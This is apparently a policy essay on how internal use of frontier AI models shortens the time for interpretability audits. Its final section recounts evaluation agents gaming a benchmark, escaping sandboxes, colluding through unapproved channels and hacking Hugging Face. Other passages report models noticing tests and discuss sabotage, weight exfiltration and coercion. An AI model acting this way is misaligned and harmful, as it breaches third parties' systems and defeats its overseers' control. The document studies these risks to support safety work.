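# Internal use of frontier AI models and the time left for interpretability audits

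## Stages between training and release, and what counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment, or internal use, means using an AI model inside the company that developed it. Staff at companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached) routinely use a new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor while customers still use the old one. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) says that companies usually use a model internally for weeks or months before customers get it. Some models never go on general sale.

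Much of the safety work on frontier AI models is due by release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this practice to product regulation, where duties begin when a product enters the market. By then, a model has already been at work inside the company, often with access that no customer would get. This is a problem for every kind of safety check, including interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. Interpretability researchers can't start until training has produced a model worth studying, and they may need to finish before staff start using it. How much time they have depends on how developers train and test models, and on what counts as "deployment."

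### From pretraining to public release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program feeds the model a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a piece of code or another model.

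Many of these practice tasks involve tools, so the model runs programs and edits files before anyone has decided to deploy it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal deployments as the workloads the company considered riskiest, because both can give an advanced model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

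Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), at intervals during training, and judge from the results when one is good enough to do real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, describes what happened next in unusual detail. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as its capability and safety results from training looked good enough. Anthropic was more worried about this model. It had run evaluations throughout post-training, giving the model set tasks and recording what it did, and when the first deployable version was ready, it added a 24-hour pilot stage. During the pilot, only a small testing group could use the model, and they could not use it in agentic tools, which let a model take actions such as running code as well as answer questions. This ruled out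 Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, and research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the restrictions.

The model became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published the card and announced that selected partners that maintain important software would get access, for defensive security work only. A few outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. Anthropic decided against the last stage, public release.

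Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, distinguishes two kinds of public release: a closed release, where the model runs inside Meta's products, and an open release, where outsiders can get the weights. It also allows for more restricted access through "limited deployment" to vetted outsiders and "controlled deployment" to a small percentage of product users.

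In practice, the stages overlap, and the model changes as it passes through them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects developers' own statements on this. During late training of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic put several snapshots into provisional internal use, and a growing number of staff used them. Developers also make separate versions, such as a "helpful-only" model that complies with any request, which researchers use to measure what the model could do if it never refused. So the model that staff use in the first week, the model that an auditor studies and the model that a customer eventually buys may be three different sets of weights.

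### Audits, assurance and the two gates

An interpretability audit examines a particular checkpoint using evidence from inside it. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Ordinary evaluations use only the model's output. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the activations or weights, can try to work out what patterns in the activations represent. The auditor can then investigate questions that the output alone may not settle, such as whether the model represented an action as forbidden while taking it.

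Anthropic used several methods of this sort on Mythos Preview:

- Dictionary learning breaks activations down into a large vocabulary of recurring features, which researchers label by looking at what sets each one off.
- A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether a given concept is present.
- In steering, a researcher strengthens or suppresses a pattern while the model runs and watches whether the behaviour changes. This is some evidence that the pattern has an effect and isn't just sitting there.
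- An activation verbaliser decodes activations into ordinary language.

In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence in the model's internals that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere, so this finding affects how far to trust the suite's other scores.

A test score records how a model did on a set of tasks. Assurance is evidence and an argument, both open to checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a more capable model gets new kinds of work and can do more damage in it, which a score for good behaviour doesn't measure. On assessments that isolate the model's inclinations, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared to pose a lower risk than recent models like Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged the overall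 risk from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend) to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

Meta formally separates evaluation results from the judgement of residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and treats the results as one input into that judgement. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, it should write a risk report and argue why the model is safe to deploy. A structured, evidence-based argument of this kind is called a safety case. An interpretability audit could supply some of the evidence for a safety case but could hardly supply all of it, because the case must also cover matters outside the model, such as what permissions it has and who monitors it.

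A release gate requires a developer to finish certain safety work before offering a model to outsiders, while an internal-use gate requires the work earlier, before the developer uses the model internally. Anthropic's 24-hour window was a small internal-use gate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, bars it from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. This rule could be either kind of gate, depending on whether "deploying" includes internal use. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

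### Exclusive availability or privileged tasks

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The paper comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Under this definition, a system is internally deployed once it is available within the developer and to nobody outside, even if no one has used it yet.

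Within the company, the definition is broad. Users may include the whole company, one team, the chief executive alone, or other AI systems, and uses may range from help with e-mail to a "virtual coworker" that makes project decisions by itself. The definition excludes anything customers can also use. Read literally, it stops covering a model that rewrites the company's training code on the day the model goes on sale, even if the model keeps doing so.

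Kwon and Casper, too, limit internal deployment to systems used exclusively inside the company, and they distinguish it from development, when tools exist but are not yet operational. They define an internally deployed system as one that is functioning, performing tasks and generating value.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define internally deployed models as those "deployed within labs to conduct privileged tasks", whether or not the models are also on sale. A task is privileged if it materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems for building and serving models. They include models that are also on sale because what people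 want to know about internal use (how much autonomy the model has, what controls surround it, how far it has automated research) matters just as much for those models. They prefer a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. They argue that unreleased models pose a distinct problem because outsiders can't easily judge how capable such a model is or what a thief could do with it.

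That seems right about public models, but the list of privileged tasks has gaps. Kwon and Casper describe a company that gives a highly capable system full access to data on users' behaviour, emotional responses and social connections to make its products more engrossing. Pistillo mentions use in personnel and legal departments. A chief executive might ask an unreleased model for advice on strategy. None of these uses is on the list, and the first and last could matter a good deal. Charnock and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that an unreleased model in internal use is very likely to do privileged work as well. This prediction is probably right, but a company that wanted to stay outside the definition could avoid giving the model such work.

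The word "exclusively" in Stix and colleagues' definition may rule out less than its critics suppose. The definition applies to AI *systems*, which include prompts and attached databases as well as the weights. A public model with a private prompt and write access to the company's code is therefore arguably a system that nobody outside has. Kwon and Casper seem to rely on something like this, since their first example is Claude Code, a commercial product, configured to access a company's private codebase. On that reading the two definitions overlap a lot, but nearly any in-house set-up of a public model becomes a separate exclusive system, so the word "exclusively" rules out very little.

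Internal deployment can also be defined by what the model does. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, assesses misalignment risk from AI *agents* used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This scope suits concerns about models that act through tools, but applies less well to a model that only assigns scores.

### Five hard cases

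| Case | Exclusive availability | Exclusive and operational | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model run only in a sandboxed evaluation | Yes, read literally | No | No |
| Model that grades training data | Yes if unreleased, doubtful if public | Yes if unreleased, doubtful if public | Yes |
| Unreleased checkpoint used by ten researchers | Yes | Yes, if they do real work with it | Yes, if the work is on the list |
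| Model used by staff and shared with selected partners | No, read literally | No, read literally | Yes, for privileged work |
| Public model with its safeguards removed for staff | Yes, as a separate system | Yes, once at work | Only for privileged work |

Evaluating a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, literally counts as internal deployment under Stix and colleagues' definition, because the evaluators have access to the model and the definition lists learning about new capabilities among the purposes of internal access. Kwon and Casper still count it as development. Charnock and colleagues include "model evaluations" among their privileged tasks, but they mean evaluations that a model carries out, whereas here the model is being tested. A gate on internal use more or less has to exempt sandbox evaluations, because nobody can examine how a model behaves without running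 it, and a model could never pass a gate that required this examination before its first run.

Evaluation runs still carry risk. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. After an incident involving Hugging Face in summer 2026, it extended the monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. A sandboxed evaluation therefore needs containment and monitoring from the start, even though the assurance can only come afterwards.

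The grader is hard to classify because it may have no tools and no human user. It takes in answers and outputs scores. Stix and colleagues allow for AI systems as the only users, so an unreleased grader counts as internally deployed by their account. The list in Charnock and colleagues includes generating training data but does not explicitly mention grading. In reinforcement learning, however, the scores determine what the next model learns, so grading clearly shapes development. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a misaligned model could poison its successor's training data, and a grader has an obvious opportunity to do so. A gate that applied only to agentic use would not cover the grader. Models already contribute to the training of other models, as when Mythos Preview was trained partly on synthetic data from other models.

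A pilot limited to the ten researchers can still count as internal deployment. None of the definitions here depends on the number of users, and there seems little reason why one should. Ten people who can let a model launch training runs may expose the company to more risk than a thousand who use it to tidy their prose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which the company observed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited use. It is debatable whether a pilot is "operational" if its only purpose is to find faults, but it is operational once the researchers rely on the results in their work.

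After 7 April, partners as well as Anthropic's own staff had access to Mythos Preview. Read literally, the exclusivity condition implies that Anthropic's internal deployment ended when the partners got access, although nothing need have changed for its staff. Stix and colleagues evidently don't intend this, because they count government partners and outside testers among the groups who might have privileged access. Pistillo cites a looser definition, by Acharya and Delaney, that allows for a few external experts. Meta, by contrast, reserves "internal deployment" for models that only its own personnel can use. The privileged-task definition works best in this case, because what partners do with a model has no bearing on what it does in the developer's own training pipeline.

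A developer can remove safeguards from a public model by going back to a helpful-only version or by turning off the outer content filters. A helpful-only version has different weights, so an interpretability audit of the public model may not carry over to it. If staff use the same weights without the filters, evidence about the internals should carry over fairly well, but any part of the safety argument that relied on the filters no longer holds. Stix and colleagues point out that a helpful-only model behind an internal application gives its users capabilities that the external version withholds. Under the privileged-task definition, whether use of the stripped model counts as internal deployment depends on the task, since stress-testing safeguards is safety research and asking the model private questions is not.

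### When an internal-use gate would apply

Charnock and colleagues wrote their definition for disclosure. They note that tying reports to new privileged uses and material changes in risk avoids the question of when in a model's life to report. They propose a report at every significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. A gate needs a date, so anyone designing one has to answer the question of timing.

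The deadline for auditing Mythos Preview depends on what counts as internal deployment. If availability alone counts, the audit had to be complete before the small testing group got the model, which is impossible if the testers are the auditors. If the model has to be operational, the deadline is probably 24 February. The privileged-task definition probably gives the same date, unless an earlier snapshot had already been used to grade data or debug a training run. The deadline would then be earlier, but only Anthropic could say by how much. With a release gate, the deadline would have been 7 April, or whenever the first outside pilot user logged in.

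The definitions also differ on whether a model can go through the gate twice. Under the exclusivity definition, a model permanently stops counting as internally deployed once it is released. Under the privileged-tasks definition, a model that has been on sale for months goes through the gate when someone gives it a job in the training pipeline. The latter creates more gates and more work for auditors, but it also adds a check when the model's access changes.

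A workable compromise is to define internal deployment as making a model available *for work* inside the company that developed it. The company can record the date the model becomes available, which comes before the first task. "For work" excludes the sandboxed evaluation and includes the grader and the ten researchers. The definition doesn't require exclusivity, so a model still counts if partners or the public also have access. It is broad enough to cover a lawyer who drafts contracts with the new model, and a full interpretability audit before that use would be hard to justify. The list of privileged tasks is more useful here for deciding how much assurance a use requires than for deciding whether the use counts.

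It also remains unclear what counts as "a model". Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously through fine-tuning and new connections to other systems, without the discrete versions that customers demand. An audit examines one checkpoint, but staff will soon be using the next. If every snapshot of Opus 4.6 that went into provisional use had counted as a new model, Anthropic would have needed an audit of each one while the next was already in training.

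## How internal use shortens the time available for assurance

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer can endanger the public just by having a powerful model or using it internally. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. The model could also act on aims that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. On this view, a safety test before release can come too late for a frontier model, although it comes early enough for most products, such as cars and drugs.

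Applied to audits, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers put new models to work internally before they release them.
2. Internal use carries some of the risks that the assurance is supposed to cover.
3. An audit takes calendar time.
4. So if a developer schedules an audit backwards from the release date, the assurance arrives after the company has already run some of those risks.

The first two premises imply that the audit will be late. If premise 3 were false, the team could easily fix this by doing the audit on the morning before staff got the model.

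Premise 1 depends on dates, and developers publish few of them. Premise 2 depends on what models have done inside companies and how much damage they could do with the access they have there. Interpretability is relevant to only some of the risks METR describes. Studying a model's activations won't prevent theft of its weights, and METR points out that this risk starts once the weights exist and continues even if the company stops using them. An audit can help much more with misaligned agents, so premise 2 most needs evidence about them. METR adds that agents could also misbehave during training, before an internal-use gate would apply.

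Premise 3 depends on how long interpretability work takes and how much a hurried version misses. Some evidence comes from a related field, testing by outside evaluators for dangerous capabilities. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who get one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to design new methods, build testing software suited to the model, or rerun failed tests. Interpretability teams inside the company may be faster because they already have the weights and tools, but they will still need time.

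The conclusion also assumes that no law or company policy already requires the work to finish earlier. It is not a reason to drop pre-release testing, which METR calls necessary but insufficient. At a minimum, METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

### Counting the days

Let C be the date of the first checkpoint fit to audit, I the start of internal agentic use, and R the release date. The assurance window, meaning the time auditors have, is R − C under a release gate and I − C under an internal-use gate. Moving the deadline forward from release to internal use therefore costs the auditors

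(R − C) − (I − C) = R − I.

C cancels out, which is convenient because outsiders seldom know it.

R − I is also the longest that staff could be using a model before the results arrive from an audit that is due by release and finishes on time. Suppose an audit starts at C and takes A days. It finishes by release if A is no more than R − C. If A is also more than I − C, staff will have been using the model for C + A − I days when the results arrive.

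Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview dates internal use from 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour pilot, and the announcement to 7 April. The gap between internal use and release, R − I, is therefore 42 days. If the first deployable version was also the first one worth auditing, C was about 23 February, which gives auditors one day under an internal-use gate and 43 under a release gate. A three-week audit starting on 23 February would have finished on 16 March, 22 days before the release deadline but 20 days after staff began using the model.

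The date for I is fairly certain, but C and R are less so. Anthropic saw early signs of very strong capabilities during training, so an interpretability team could perhaps have started useful work before 23 February. The gap would be shorter than 42 days if it were counted to the first outside pilot use instead of the announcement.

The gap between internal use and release would be much longer if measured to general release. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That was 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Because Fable 5 is a successor, this is the gap for a class of model, not for one set of weights.

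### Other documented gaps

For other models, the available dates mostly put a floor or a ceiling on the gap.

| Model | From | To | Interval | Bearing on R − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's pre-release safety work | Release in 2023 | About six months | Suggestive only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement and partner access, 7 April | 42 days | Direct measurement |
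| GPT-5.6 | METR's evaluation, 26 June 2026 | Release, 9 July | 13 days | Suggestive only |
| Claude Opus 5 | End of training data, May 2026 | Release, 24 July | 54 to 84 days | Probable ceiling |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Results public by 7 October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November | At least 48 days | Floor |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study that gives it as an example of a company keeping its developments internal. OpenAI reported spending those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Staff may also have used the model for ordinary work then, but the figure doesn't show that they did.

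METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of the Sol version of GPT-5.6, dated 26 June, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) puts the release at 9 July. OpenAI must have had a version good enough for outsiders to test at least 13 days before release. Its own staff were probably already using it, but the two dates don't prove it.

The Opus 5 row is an inference from the model's knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic gives as May 2026. Anthropic released the model on 24 July, after staff had used early snapshots under monitoring. Nobody can use a model before its training data exists, so staff probably used anything close to the final model for twelve weeks at most, and possibly for much less. They could have used earlier snapshots, trained on less data, before that.

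### Models that stay inside the company

If a company never releases a model, an audit required only before release never falls due, no matter how long staff use the model or what they use it for. Requiring the audit before internal use sets a deadline even then.

OpenAI's mathematics results show how much work a model can do before it is released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company published 722 papers from a model it had not released. OpenAI had tried the model on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An Anthropic mathematician also presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, after working on it with an unreleased research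 version of Claude.

A release gate would not have required an audit before either project. Proving theorems isn't an especially alarming use, but a company with a model this strong has good reason to try it on its own research too.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. One idea was to keep the models internal and sell products built on them for science, mathematics and business.

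The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean very different numbers of people at companies of this size. The report is good evidence that the debate is happening, but it doesn't help much in predicting the outcome.

Keeping a model internal makes sense if the main worry is misuse by customers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because outsiders could have used its hacking skills to attack software. Keeping a model internal makes much less sense if the worry is that nobody can control it, since staff would be giving it access to the company's own code and computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If internal use continues at the old pace, slower releases will lengthen R − I.

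In the interview study on automating AI research, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One participant expected companies to withhold the large model and sell distilled versions, which are cheaper models trained to imitate it. A release gate would then apply to the distilled models, so auditors could do everything it required without examining the model that was doing the company's research. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment because what a company does with its best internal systems determines which products exist later, and when.

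A regular schedule can also set a deadline. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at four companies, in an exercise designed to be repeated periodically and not tied to releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October. Periodic assessments will eventually cover a model that is never sold, but they could do so months after staff start using it, because they aren't tied to the start of internal use either.

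### Early audits of a changing model

Auditors who need more time than I − C allows can start on an earlier checkpoint, which moves C back. But the developer is still training the model at that point. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times, partly in response to what earlier versions had done in internal use, and believes the final version is greatly improved. An audit from late February might have described faults that later training removed, or missed faults that it introduced.

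For internal use, though, the early version may be the right one to audit. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all involving earlier versions, which had access to the company's systems at the time. Auditing only the final version would have helped the partners who received it in April, but staff would have learned little about the model they were using in March.

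Some findings may carry over from one checkpoint to the next. In Anthropic's biology work on Mythos Preview, expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and uplift trials (which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task) took too long to run on the final version. Anthropic instead ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot and compared the snapshots' scores on quick automated tests. Based on those scores, it was confident that the two had comparable capabilities in the areas that mattered.

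An interpretability team could try something similar by studying an early checkpoint slowly and then running quick checks on each later one. This seems promising but harder to justify than in biology, because two checkpoints can get the same score for different reasons, and an interpretability audit examines those reasons. The team would need to test whether a probe or a labelled feature from the early checkpoint still picks out the same thing in each later one.

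Evidence can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. A three-day-old audit could already be incomplete if someone has since connected the model to the training cluster.

### Short gaps and gaps spent on testing

A developer might reply that R − I is usually short, or that staff spend most of it on safety testing, so little risky work happens before the audit is due. Some evidence supports this. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the weeks or months of internal deployment as a period of "safety testing, evaluation, and iteration", and OpenAI described its six months with GPT-4 similarly. The Opus 5 dates are compatible with a short gap.

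The 42 days cannot be divided cleanly into testing days and working days, because testing and ordinary work go on at the same time and are sometimes the same activity. For example, an engineer who asks the model to fix a real bug while a monitor is running is doing both. Anthropic says that staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development and found it very valuable. It also counts monitored internal use among the evidence for its alignment assessments of both Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

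Monitored internal use can reveal behaviour that staged tests don't, and no audit before first use could replace it. This partly justifies starting internal use before assurance is complete. But a company that learns about a model this way takes the risk in order to measure it, because it gets this evidence only after giving the model access.

A short gap between internal use and release makes the problem smaller, but it also weakens the case against requiring an audit before internal use. If the audit can already finish by release, this requirement would delay internal use by at most R − I days, the length of the gap. With a five-day gap, staff would wait at most five days. With Mythos Preview, they might have waited six weeks, a serious delay for a company that wants to use its best model to develop the next one. The release might also slip if it depended on what staff learned from using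 the model.

Nobody outside the companies can say how long the typical gap is. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a "significant information gap" about internal deployment in April 2025. A year later, Charnock and colleagues found that developers still had little guidance on what specifically to disclose. METR got unusually good access for its assessment, including non-public information about how the four companies used AI internally, but the companies decided which of that information METR could publish. Any of them could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving what could be published.

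Mythos Preview is a poor basis for estimating the average gap. Anthropic described in detail how the model came into internal use because it was exceptional, and concern about its hacking skills may have lengthened the gap. Ordinary models may have shorter gaps, or longer ones that companies have had no particular reason to mention.

So premise 1 holds for at least some of the most capable models of 2026. The gap can last six weeks, and for some models it has no end date yet. We can't estimate from the public record how long the gap is across the industry, or how much unsupervised work staff give a model in its first weeks. Developers could fairly easily fix the first problem by including the date when internal agentic use began in every system card.

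## Whether a model can do serious harm before release

Weeks of internal use before release matter only if a model can do serious harm in that time. METR named theft, insider misuse and misaligned models as the dangers. It compared the problem to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before deployment. Stix and colleagues concentrated on misaligned systems and on small groups using AI to gain power, and mentioned theft and most other insider misuse only in a footnote.

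In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. The incident is much better evidence about misaligned agents than anyone had in 2025, but it provides little evidence about theft or misuse by staff.

### Theft of the model

Customers exchange text with a model but never handle its weights. Inside the company, some staff and systems need the weights to train, test and run the model. Stix and colleagues note that company-wide access may include contractors, and that some organisations may let staff fine-tune their own versions, which are hard to track. An intruder might also run secret jobs on the company's computers without copying anything. The filters that protect a public product are separate software, so they would not hinder someone who had the weights.

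An internal-use gate does little about this, beyond keeping the number of people and machines with access small until security is ready.

There is little public evidence of models being stolen before release. According to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays a Bloomberg story, a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Their access reportedly began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. They apparently used the model without taking its weights, so the incident is better evidence that unauthorized people can get into restricted models than that models are stolen before release.

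### Misuse by insiders

An employee may be able to use a helpful-only version of a model, which refuses nothing. The employee may also be able to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues point out that someone could use this to make the model always act in that person's own interest. Their closest real example is xAI's Grok 3, whose system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The press reported on it because Grok 3 was a public product, but a similar instruction in a purely internal model might never have come out.

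Customers face refusals, content filters and terms of service. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to build such safeguards for internal use by staff, because their reputations depend less on them and because safeguards often make a model less capable. They worry most about a chief executive or small group with sole access to a system far ahead of anyone else's, who could build up economic and political power before outsiders knew the system existed.

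Staff are fewer than customers and easier to vet and identify, so the risk of ordinary crimes such as fraud may well be lower when only staff can use a model. Vetting is less of a safeguard against senior leaders, who control it. An interpretability audit could perhaps detect a hidden loyalty trained into a model, but it could not detect what a user intends to do with the model's answer.

### A misaligned model with the company's permissions

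A customer's agent normally works on the customer's own files, but an internal agent may be able to read the developer's unreleased code and security arrangements, write the code that trains later models, and run it on the company's computing clusters. Stix and colleagues think future systems could plausibly have several of these permissions at once. Without firm limits, the permissions might extend to the systems' own weights or the software that oversees them. A misaligned agent could use such access to corrupt its successor. METR adds that the agent might also try to persuade or coerce people into supporting it.

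Some kinds of internal work have fewer safeguards than others. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in a large majority of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that went wrong in July 2026. Those evaluations also lacked protections that customers' agents had: instructions to stay within bounds, filters against dangerous hacking requests, and a second model to review risky actions.

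### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Only a few staff used it, for internal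 research, and OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 went on sale on 9 July, two days before the break-in. A rule requiring an audit before release would therefore never have applied to the research model, and the deadline for auditing GPT-5.6 would have passed before the break-in.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, got out of their isolated environments and found one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without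 attacking anyone.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, stored files in someone's account at another service, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

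Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the evaluations |
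| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It concluded that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody told them to take. It blamed the missing safeguards and the models' training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating. The technical report also calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

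Calling such incidents rare may be optimistic. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. One was an internal research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In these cases the models didn't need to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it connected to the internet.

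### Evaluation runs and the internal-use gate

All of this harm happened during testing. If internal deployment means making a model available for work, as proposed earlier, sandboxed evaluations are exempt. An audit required only when staff start using a model would therefore not have covered these runs. A few staff also used the research model, so OpenAI might have had to audit it anyway, but only if that use began before July. OpenAI has not said when it began, and it had METR leave out some details of how it trained and used the model.

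Counting every evaluation as use would close this gap but leave auditors unable to run the model at all. A narrower rule that keeps small, contained runs exempt seems more workable. A company would still need some assurance before it launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks for days with the filters off.

Even this rule would have come too late for the first signs of trouble. Agents were leaving each other messages during training in May, and one of them used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Only containment and monitoring could have helped at that stage.

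It is also uncertain how much a hacking test reveals about ordinary staff use. Engineers seldom ask an agent to break into systems, they often watch what it does, and at OpenAI a monitor was usually running. But a coding agent may start with real permissions that the agents in the test had to steal, and ordinary work includes many tasks that turn out to be impossible. The few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic saw during internal use of Mythos Preview are more direct evidence, although none is known to have caused damage on this scale.

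### Whether an interpretability audit would have foreseen it

An audit that searched the research model for a hidden malicious aim would probably have found nothing, because the agents were trying to get a benchmark score. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The agents also wrote down their reasoning openly, including that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and probably unauthorised. White-box evidence is most valuable when a model's words don't reveal what it is doing, so it would have been less valuable in this case.

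Auditors would have done better to look for a disposition to cheat. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging also increased. An interpretability team with checkpoints from that run might have found a matching change in the activations. But OpenAI found the trend by reading the model's written reasoning, already knowing what to look for, so studying activations would have been a harder way to learn the same thing.

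Predicting the attack itself would have been even harder. An audit usually examines one copy of a model at a time, but this attack grew out of hundreds of agents passing each other discoveries and orders. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. The set of tasks also mattered. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

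The set-up around the model also mattered. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, giving the model ChatGPT's production prompt and surrounding software could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Evidently, weights that are fairly safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. An auditor with only the weights could perhaps have given a useful warning that this model cheats when it gets stuck, but could not have warned that it would break into another company.

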